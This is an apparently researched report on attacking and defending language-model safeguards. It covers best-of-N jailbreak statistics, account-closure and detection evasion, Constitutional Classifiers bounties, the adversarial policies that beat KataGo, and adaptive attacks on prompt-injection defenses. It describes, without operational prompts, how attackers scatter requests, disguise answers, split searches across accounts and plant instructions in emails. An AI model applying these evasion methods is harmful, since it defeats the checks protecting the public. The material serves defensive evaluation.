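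These curves all depend on how success is judged, and automatic judges make mistakes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 forbidden requests, unchanged, 100 times to Llama 2, an older open model. They counted a request as broken if at least one answer was judged a success. A check for common refusal phrases put the share of broken requests at 100%, while a language model that graded the content put it at 50%. Some answers that contained no refusal were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

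A judge's errors matter more when a jailbreak is attempted repeatedly. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks. Over 100 answers to the same request, it has a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once, so a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on most requests. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it picks one answer from many, not just the judge's accuracy on single answers.

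One of Biroli's two judges flagged 4.4% of the answers as unsafe, and the other flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind check on one model, a human agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The pattern of results held with either judge, but the success rates don't measure how often the models gave real help.

An attacker has the same difficulty. Using the first judge, they would have to look through about seven flagged answers to find a harmful one, and someone who needs a model's help with a dangerous task may not be able to tell a correct answer from one that is only plausible.

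### What closing an account does

A rate limit slows a search without ending it. At 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days. But if the per-attempt success rate varies across requests as Beta(1, 99), the attacker has a 50% chance of breaking a randomly chosen request on the first day.

Closing the account can end the search. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, fails and gets the account closed with chance *q*, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. Only the first two outcomes end the contest, so the attacker's chance of succeeding before the company closes the account is

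*p* / (*p* + *q*).

An attacker who opens a new account after every closure loses *q*/*p* accounts on average before succeeding. The table applies both formulas to a random search and a well-conceived jailbreak, with invented values for *p* and *q*.

| | Random search | Well-conceived jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds, *p* | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Chance that an attempt fails and closes the account, *q* | 0.2 | 0.05 |
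| Chance of success before closure | 5% | 95% |
| Average accounts lost per success | 20 | 0.06 |

Better detection would make little difference to the second attacker. Even if the company closed the account after every failure, *q* would rise only to 0.1 and the attacker would still succeed 90% of the time. Closures hinder the random search more when requests are harder. At *p* = 0.001, that attacker loses 200 accounts on average.

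Companies have reasons not to close an account at the first suspicious request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that first suspends a user temporarily for repeated suspicious requests, then warns them, and closes the account only if they continue. This also helps attackers. With ten attempts that carry no risk of closure, the random search has about a 10% chance of success, twice the chance shown in the table.

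### Recognizing a search in progress

To close the right accounts, a company has to detect that someone is searching. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a way to do this for image classifiers. An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers has to send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. The detection system keeps each account's recent images and compares every new image with the 50 most similar ones. If the average difference is too small, the system reports an attack and the company closes the account.

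Chen and colleagues measured the defense by how many times it detected the attacker before the attack produced one misclassified image, since the attacker loses an account with each detection. Two standard attacks triggered 288 and 6,377 detections on average. The researchers then designed attacks to disguise the similarity between queries. The best of these succeeded 76% of the time and still triggered 97 detections. They estimated that staying undetected on a single account would raise the cost of one misclassified image from about $20 to $1,500 at the prices Google then charged for a similar service.

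Closing an account also gives the attacker information, because it reveals that a recent query looked suspicious. Someone with enough accounts could use closures to learn how to avoid the detector. Chen and colleagues suggest closing a suspicious account only when it reaches one of a few preset numbers of queries. With their suggested numbers, this delay allows an attacker at most 10% more queries and hides which query caused the closure.

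A similar check can work for language models. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests the model has already refused, a pattern that best-of-N jailbreaking produces. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* strengthened the case for monitoring across queries. It recommended such monitoring and reported an automated attack that needed hundreds of thousands of queries and drew many flags.

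Similarity between requests won't reveal every kind of misuse, because a user can spread a harmful project over many requests that look innocent individually and have little in common. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that review a user's past requests and answers together and block the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. They call the results promising but conclude that attackers still have a considerable advantage.

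An attacker who sends one well-conceived prompt leaves no series of similar requests for these systems to find. The detectors can also have insight-heavy vulnerabilities. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, got past Blacklight, a well-known detector for image classifiers, by exploiting the shortcut it uses to compare images quickly. They did not need the many probes that an earlier attack had used.

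### Attackers with many accounts

A monitor that checks each account separately can miss a search that someone splits across fifty accounts. *MalProtect* (2023), a defense for malware detectors, therefore pools all users' queries and ignores who sent them. Blacklight also compares each query with everyone's. But pooling will probably produce more coincidental matches. For example, hundreds of students may send nearly the same question on the same evening after a chemistry exam.

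Defenders can also make accounts harder to replace. Chen and colleagues assumed that a new account would require something like a valid payment card or phone number. If the random search loses 20 accounts per success, replacing them adds $20 to the cost of a jailbreak at $1 per account, or $1,000 at $50 per account.

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could measure the time that account bans add to jailbreaking. A red team tries to get forbidden answers without losing accounts. When the developer would have closed an account, it instead tells the team and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team estimates the right penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts estimate the time for methods that would be illegal to test. Because the two measurements are separate, the red team can focus on jailbreaks, and the developer needs to repeat the second measurement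 only when the identity checks change.

If replacing a closed account took three hours, account closures would add 60 hours per success to the random search, but about ten minutes to the well-conceived jailbreak.

### Innocent users who repeat themselves

Chen and colleagues set their detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. They acknowledge that real services may need a lower rate. They also set the threshold using varied images in random order, whereas real customers often send similar ones, such as successive frames from a security camera.

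Lee and colleagues add a second check to deal with this. An attacker refining an image bases each query on the previous result, so the classifier's confidence scores follow a pattern over time that should not appear with ordinary camera frames. In their tests, the combined system detected every attack sequence and raised false alarms at most 6% of the time, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

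Even a 6% false-positive rate is too high for closing accounts automatically. If one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, the company would get about 60 false alarms for every real attack. The second check would probably not help against best-of-N jailbreaking either, because each random change is independent of the earlier results. The company would have to rely on similarity between prompts, but people also often send similar prompts when they reword a harmless question after a refusal.

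False alarms are therefore a good reason to use warnings and temporary suspensions, as in Clymer and colleagues' example. A company can also set different thresholds for different subjects, closing an account after fewer variations on a question about making a pathogen more contagious than on a question about medication doses.

### Searches the company can't see

None of these limits apply to open-weight models, which an attacker can download and run privately. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

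An attacker may also be able to use a downloaded model to prepare an attack on a hosted one. Chen and colleagues warned that their defense can't detect attacks developed entirely offline. In their tests, between 19% and 74% of the altered images prepared on one classifier also worked on a second, undefended one, depending on the method and on whether the attacker needed a particular wrong label. They had trained both classifiers on the same images, which real attackers usually can't do. But when an attack carries over, the company may see only one of the thousands of attempts it took to develop.

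## Human red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers

To stop an attacker who needs only one prompt, a company has to judge each prompt and answer by its content. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. The system blocks any content that a classifier flags as harmful.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company builds its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Recipes for mustard are acceptable, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not. Claude uses these rules to write many example prompts and answers of both kinds. To add variety, Anthropic translates the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trains the classifiers on the result, along with ordinary harmless questions so that the classifiers learn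 not to block too much.

A group of 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one method that would get Claude, protected by a prototype of the classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic then built a more practical version. Of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the new classifiers. Those attempts drew heavily on known attacks, so Anthropic still needed people to try to invent new ones.

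### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic put the system online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons that participants had to get Claude to answer in detail. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, an average of 11 hours each.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Another used a borderline universal jailbreak, which needed changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last question. The other two used methods that did not meet Anthropic's criteria for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, about $15 for each hour spent by all participants combined.

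The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and update the classifiers when it discovered a new attack.

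The late successes suggest that participants were learning. If each of the four had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing on the last two would have been (2/7)^4, or about one in 150. Some delay was inevitable because participants had to work through the levels, and the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may have drawn more effort later. Still, the pattern doesn't look like 300,000 independent tries, each with the same small chance of success.

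### Screening the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that got past the classifiers in further testing, exposing a weakness in the design. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier doesn't detect it. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier doesn't flag it.

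Both families exploited the fact that each classifier saw only half of the exchange. Without the other half, a reply such as "yes, the second one" could refer to anything.

Training the output classifier on more examples of disguised answers would probably have helped against those disguises and similar ones, but attackers can always invent others. Some disguised answers also make sense only alongside the question. If the same words could be an innocent answer to a different question, a classifier given only the answer can't distinguish the two, however many examples it is trained on.

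Anthropic instead built an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then checks the answer as Claude writes it, always in the context of the conversation. A scattered request often becomes recognizable in the answer, because Claude puts the pieces back together to respond. A disguised answer is also easier to spot next to the prompt that called for the disguise.

Cunningham and colleagues did this without a new training method, by taking the kind of classifier they already used for prompts and giving it the answers too. This is fairly good evidence that the missing context was the problem, although the new design also checked answers with a larger model than the old one did. The larger model is part of the reason the exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run.

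Two later versions use less compute. In the two-stage system, a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a better classifier, which makes the decision. The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals that Claude already produces as it writes. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also examines it, and the system combines the two scores.

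The final system needs 3.5% as much compute as the old design. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged one request in 2,000. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each one. The attackers looked for a method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if at least six of the eight answers each score at least half as high as an unprotected model's.

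| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The exchange classifier's rate looks about half that of the old design, but two is a very small number. Suppose the two designs were really equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of their combined 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The chances of finding zero, one or two on the exchange classifier are then

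0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

So even with no real difference between the designs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. Testing the exchange classifier with 695,000 queries, as many as the old design received, would not have been conclusive either. At the observed rate, testers would have found about six vulnerabilities, compared with 13 in the old design, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 8% of the time.

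The final system's single vulnerability is even weaker evidence of improvement. If the system were no better than the two-stage system, a result this good or better would occur about half the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the old design, a count this low would occur only about one time in 22.

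These calculations treat the discoveries as independent, but one skilled participant may submit several related attacks. Such clusters make large gaps more likely to arise by chance, so the calculations may understate that probability.

The rules also changed before the tests of the last two systems. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. The practice questions and criteria should make discoveries more frequent, while lower rewards for partial attacks might make them rarer. We can't tell which effect was larger, so comparisons between the first two systems and the last two are especially uncertain.

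### Ideas that take days

A rate per query is a natural measure for best-of-N jailbreaking, but a poorer one for an attacker who spends days developing a method. Suppose someone thinks for four days, sends 50 prompts and breaks the system. A defender can learn little from those 50 prompts about how much effort the discovery took, and even less from the thousands of failed prompts that other participants sent.

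Unproductive queries can also make a system look safer. If one participant had sent the exchange classifier another 100,000 variations of an attack that never worked, its measured rate would have improved from one vulnerability per 113,000 queries to one per 163,000, with no change in the defense. As a precaution against inflated counts, Cunningham and colleagues left out users who triggered the classifiers on 5% of their queries or fewer, because some people might have joined the program to use the model for free.

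Hours are a better measure of the effort needed to find an idea, but the available figures have problems too. The four attacks that worked on all eight questions in the old design took a self-reported average of 27 hours each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, but a single case is weak evidence of a large improvement, and the five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of only 33 hours.

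These times also leave out the hours spent by everyone who failed. The person who found the final system's one high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, while all participants together spent about 1,736. Similarly, the run that found the OpenBSD bug cost $50, but the search that included it cost $20,000. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest discovery on every other system took less than 30 hours. But the final system had only one discovery, and a system with 13 has more chances to produce a quick one.

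The headline result is that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. The public challenge of 2025 produced one in about 3,700 hours. Even if the final system were no harder to break than that, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be

e^(−1,736/3,700) ≈ 63%.

The result also depends on a strict standard. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on most of the target questions, but their headline result is about jailbreaks that work on all eight. The attack they found worked on six or seven.

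A footnote about the two-stage system gives a better reason for caution. Participants in that bounty also failed to find an attack that worked on all eight questions, despite sending almost three times as many queries as the final system received. But expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty measured what its participants could find with their time and tools.

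### How much ability a jailbreak costs

Some attacks get past the classifiers but leave the model much less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer reduced its score to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the attack that reduced the score to 32.3% removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

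An attacker might therefore evade the classifiers and still get poor instructions. Cunningham and colleagues didn't treat this as a reliable defense, because the two attacks reduced the quality of the model's answers by such different amounts that someone could probably find an attack that reduced it less.

Later results supported them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost only 7.7% when given as much time as possible to reason. Stronger models are better at following the complicated instructions in many jailbreaks, so an attack that makes one model's answers much worse may not do the same to the company's next model.

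Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each attack evaded Anthropic's classifiers on 25 harmful biology prompts. Most attacks almost never evaded them. Some complicated ones succeeded on 52% to 92% of the prompts but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, which evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model, and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%.

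Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task, several jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe to release.

### The classifiers in late 2026

The classifiers have remained hard for people to break. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker jailbreaks for three others, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). This doesn't show that the classifiers had improved since the public challenge, because 430 hours is less than an eighth of the time people spent on that challenge.

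In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had outperformed the human participants in its bounties. Anthropic ran the system on eight bounty challenges with three generations of biology classifiers and compared the results with the best human entries from programs held between April and September. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, in 24 to 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. Anthropic had not expected to reach this goal until January 2027.

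The system, called Anvil, is built on Claude and doesn't always need more queries than people do. 凤凰网 reports that in a separate test, Anvil found the first substantial leak of information about a model's reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200. A limit of 10,000 requests based on the human results would have seemed safe but wouldn't have stopped Anvil from finding the leak.

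Classifiers also can't block traffic that doesn't pass through them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its biology classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If anyone in those exchanges had asked for forbidden biological information, Claude's training to refuse would have been the only safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that faults in the surrounding software can be as effective as a jailbreak, and recommended testing the whole system in addition to the classifiers.

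By late November, Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that guard against misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." In the quoted statement, Amodei doesn't mention Anvil or specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers failed to stop. His statement suggests that a classifier good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, since the same jailbreak gives an attacker more help with a more capable model.

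## Adversarial training in Go programs and language models

Constitutional Classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs from outside. A developer can also make the model itself harder to attack through adversarial training, which in its full form is a loop:

1. Find inputs that make the model fail.
2. Train the model to respond correctly to them.
3. Search for inputs that make the new version fail, and repeat.

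Some developers stop after the second step, training on a fixed collection of known attacks and then testing the model on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that this fails quickly against an attacker who adapts. They write that in research on image classifiers, only searching for new attacks throughout training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

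The full loop tries to find the model settings θ that minimize

average over tasks *x* of [ max over attacks *a* in *A* of *L*(θ, *x*, *a*) ].

*L* measures how badly the model does on task *x* under attack *a*, and *A* is the set of attacks the search can reach. The worst attack depends on θ and can change whenever the model does, so the developer has to search again. Training on a fixed collection replaces *A* with a short list. In both cases, the formula doesn't directly train the model to resist attacks outside *A*.

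Go is a good test of the limits of adversarial training because the best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and winning is a clear measure of success.

### An adversary for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses these to search possible continuations. It usually plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

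Self-play did not expose all of KataGo's weaknesses because its opponent had the same blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a separate program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

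A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points, and it won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't look ahead. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues fixed the flaw with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

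Attacking the patched program produced a completely different adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate fell only one move before the capture. The patched program lost 95.7% of games when it examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than any human. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

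Finding this "cyclic" attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

### How people learned the trick

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) names Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the research, as the amateur who beat KataGo. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

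Pelrine's version also worked better on other programs. The trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never faced. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when the program was examining 100,000 positions per move, and other people have since used the trick on several leading programs. The adversary, which took heavy search to train, had learned to exploit KataGo's particular replies. People learned from its games that these programs misjudge rings, a more general idea that a good player could use with very little search.

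### Three defenses that new adversaries beat

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the new version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. The adversary still won by capturing rings of stones, but in a slightly different way.

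*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, which had continued into 2024. The second was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods step by step, and its developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues estimated that their program played at the level of top humans when it examined 32,768 positions per move.

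New adversaries beat all three.

| Defense | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | "Gift" attack, which doesn't use rings | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic variant with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of the full loop | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
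| Same | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic variant | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks took little computing compared with the programs they beat. The gift attack took 6% as much as its target and the separately trained adversary took less than 5%, but the ninth-round adversary took 26%.

The 42% loss rate makes the nine-round defense look weaker than it was, because the adversary responsible had developed alongside the defended program through every round. An outside attacker wouldn't normally have access to those intermediate versions, so the separately trained adversary is a better model of an outsider. It won 4% of games at 4,096 positions, and its progress had leveled off, whereas the original cyclic adversary had won more than 95% at that setting against KataGo without adversarial training.

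The defense gave much less protection when KataGo looked ahead less. At 256 positions per move, the separately trained adversary was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat undefended KataGo. The defensive training seems to have helped mainly when KataGo also looked far ahead, which makes every game slower.

These results are more than two years old. KataGo's developers have since released a transformer network, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. But that report is about ordinary games, which the original KataGo also played superbly. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that a transformer alone removes the weakness, though they don't rule out that a much deeper one might.

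### Twelve language-model defenses

Attackers have far more freedom against language models than they do in Go. In 2025 experiments, Nasr and colleagues attacked defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. For example, an email might contain text that makes an AI assistant send the user's private files to a stranger.

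They used four methods:

- **Gradients.** A program calculates which changes to the text should make the forbidden output more likely. Nasr and colleagues used this on only one defense because they find it unreliable for text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking language model makes five attempts in a session and sees the response and a score after each. Training then strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. The attacker gets 32 sessions for each test case.
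- **Automated search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, another scores the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied set of the best. It makes up to 800 queries per test case.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the best automated result for each defense. Each rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker found a working attack, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

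| How the defense works | Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hides a test from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed every time |
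| | MELON | 95% |

(The defenses protect different models and face different tests, so the rates don't rank them. The figure for MELON assumes that the attacker knows how it works. Without that knowledge, the search succeeded in 76% of cases.)

PIGuard looks strongest, but it also interfered with ordinary work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks without a filter and 39% with PIGuard.

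The three trained models all learned from attacks that their developers generated with rules and automated optimization. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on a standard test with fixed prompts. Nasr and colleagues measured a success rate of 5% with the test's standard attack and 96% with a search that could adapt to the model. The fixed test also understated the vulnerability of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini without any added defense, where the success rate rose from 0% to 75% with adaptive search.

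Against most defenses, the reinforcement-learning attacker's scores rose gradually, but against Data Sentinel it failed almost completely until about halfway through training, when it found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them. A tester who had stopped earlier would have seen a flat discovery curve and might have concluded that the defense was secure.

### People against automated search

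Nasr and colleagues also compared people with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both had attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on each of the 29.

This comparison favors the people because it counts a case as broken if any one of them succeeded. Several hundred people usually tried each case, while the search had a single run. If each of 300 people had only a 1% chance of breaking a case, there would still be a 95% chance that at least one would succeed.

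The gap between the search and individual people is much smaller. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded on 75%, about two cases more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This comparison isn't quite fair to people either, because they chose how much effort to spend on each case, while the search worked through every case systematically.

More runs would probably have helped the search. If failures were just bad luck and every run had a 69% chance of success, three runs would break 97% of cases. If the search never produced the right kind of idea, repeating it would achieve little. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs, which suggests that luck explains at least some of the failures. They also found that a single run usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so starting again would probably have been more useful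 than continuing.

By late 2026, automated attackers had caught up with people in at least one area. Anthropic's Anvil matched or beat the best human entries on the company's biology classifiers. Anvil attacked different defenses from those in Nasr and colleagues' study, so we can't infer how it would have done on the study's 29 cases. Still, their 2025 finding that people collectively outperform automated search no longer reliably predicts who will find a flaw first.

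### What the training gains

Nasr and colleagues conclude that MetaSecAlign offers "essentially no protection" against attackers who adapt, which is reasonable if the attacker has unlimited attempts. But MetaSecAlign is a modified version of Llama 3.3, an open model, so their data also show roughly what the training changed.

| | Llama 3.3 | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 57% | 73% |
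| Success of a fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success of the automated search | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries before a successful search first worked | 14 | 37 |

The adversarial training stopped most attackers who reuse a known prompt, and it didn't make the model less useful on this test. It also made the search take over twice as long. If a company could cut off each attacker after 37 queries, about half of the searches that now succeed would fail, and the success rate would drop to roughly 48%. The limit wouldn't stop someone who can develop the attack on a private copy of the model.

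Searching for attacks during training may help more. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes AdvGame, which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The table gives the success rates of three established attack methods before and after this training. PAIR and TAP use a language model to write and refine readable prompts, while GCG uses gradients and often produces strings that look like nonsense.

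| Attack | Original model | After AdvGame | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 6.3-fold |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 4.9-fold |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 2.4-fold |

The protection was strongest against readable prompts, which were the main focus of the training. This fits the view that adversarial training works best within the space it searches, although some protection carried over to GCG. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, showed the opposite pattern. It reduced GCG's success rate to 23.4% but PAIR's only to 37.2%, so the kind of attack used in training can't fully explain the results.

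These attacks adapt to a model's answers, but nobody designed them specifically to exploit AdvGame. Nasr and colleagues criticize this kind of test, in which developers run standard attacks with modest budgets. The figures are good evidence that AdvGame makes standard attacks less effective, but weaker evidence of how well it works against an attacker who studies the defense.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose automated attacker rewrites prompt injections until they get past a defense, makes the corresponding objection to retraining. If a developer trains a detector on AutoDojo's attacks, AutoDojo can always run its search again on the improved detector. But this argument leaves out how much work each new search takes. If every round of retraining doubled that work, ten rounds would multiply it by 1,024. If the work stayed the same, the developer would gain only the time needed for the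 next search.

The developer also needs computing power. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round loop, finding attacks took 18 times as much of it as training KataGo to resist them. A developer can avoid most of that computation by waiting for other people to find the attacks.

### Retraining after an attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a company could do this if it saw just one successful example of a new jailbreak method. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of that example, applying the same method to other forbidden requests. Peng and colleagues then used the imitations, along with harmless prompts, to retrain a classifier that screens user inputs.

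They tested this on six jailbreak methods and three language models, all from 2024 or earlier. Retraining the classifier on one example of each method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts using the same methods, and by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions of the methods that the classifier hadn't seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose very little.

Much of this benefit came from the imitations. When the classifier trained only on copies of the original examples, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded across the original methods and their modified versions. With the full set of imitations, this fell to about 1.3%. One person's idea gives the defender a small region to search, which a language model can cover with little compute.

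The modified versions were also fixed in advance. Nobody kept adjusting attacks against the retrained classifier until one worked, which is how the KataGo adversary recovered. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the system might design methods to exploit it.

Even so, retraining can change the kind of attack a company faces. Suppose a jailbreak works on 90% of attempts, and retraining reduces this to 6%. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But about 47 of the 50 would fail, leaving a series of similar requests that account-level monitoring could detect.

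The speed of the response also matters. If users make 1,000 attempts a day with the original jailbreak and the company takes three days to fix it, users get 2,700 forbidden answers first. This may be tolerable for spam, or for a harmful project that needs weeks of help from the model. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough where one answer could cause serious harm. Rapid response also depends on the company noticing the jailbreak, and the researchers assume that the company can recognize harmful answers after sending them.

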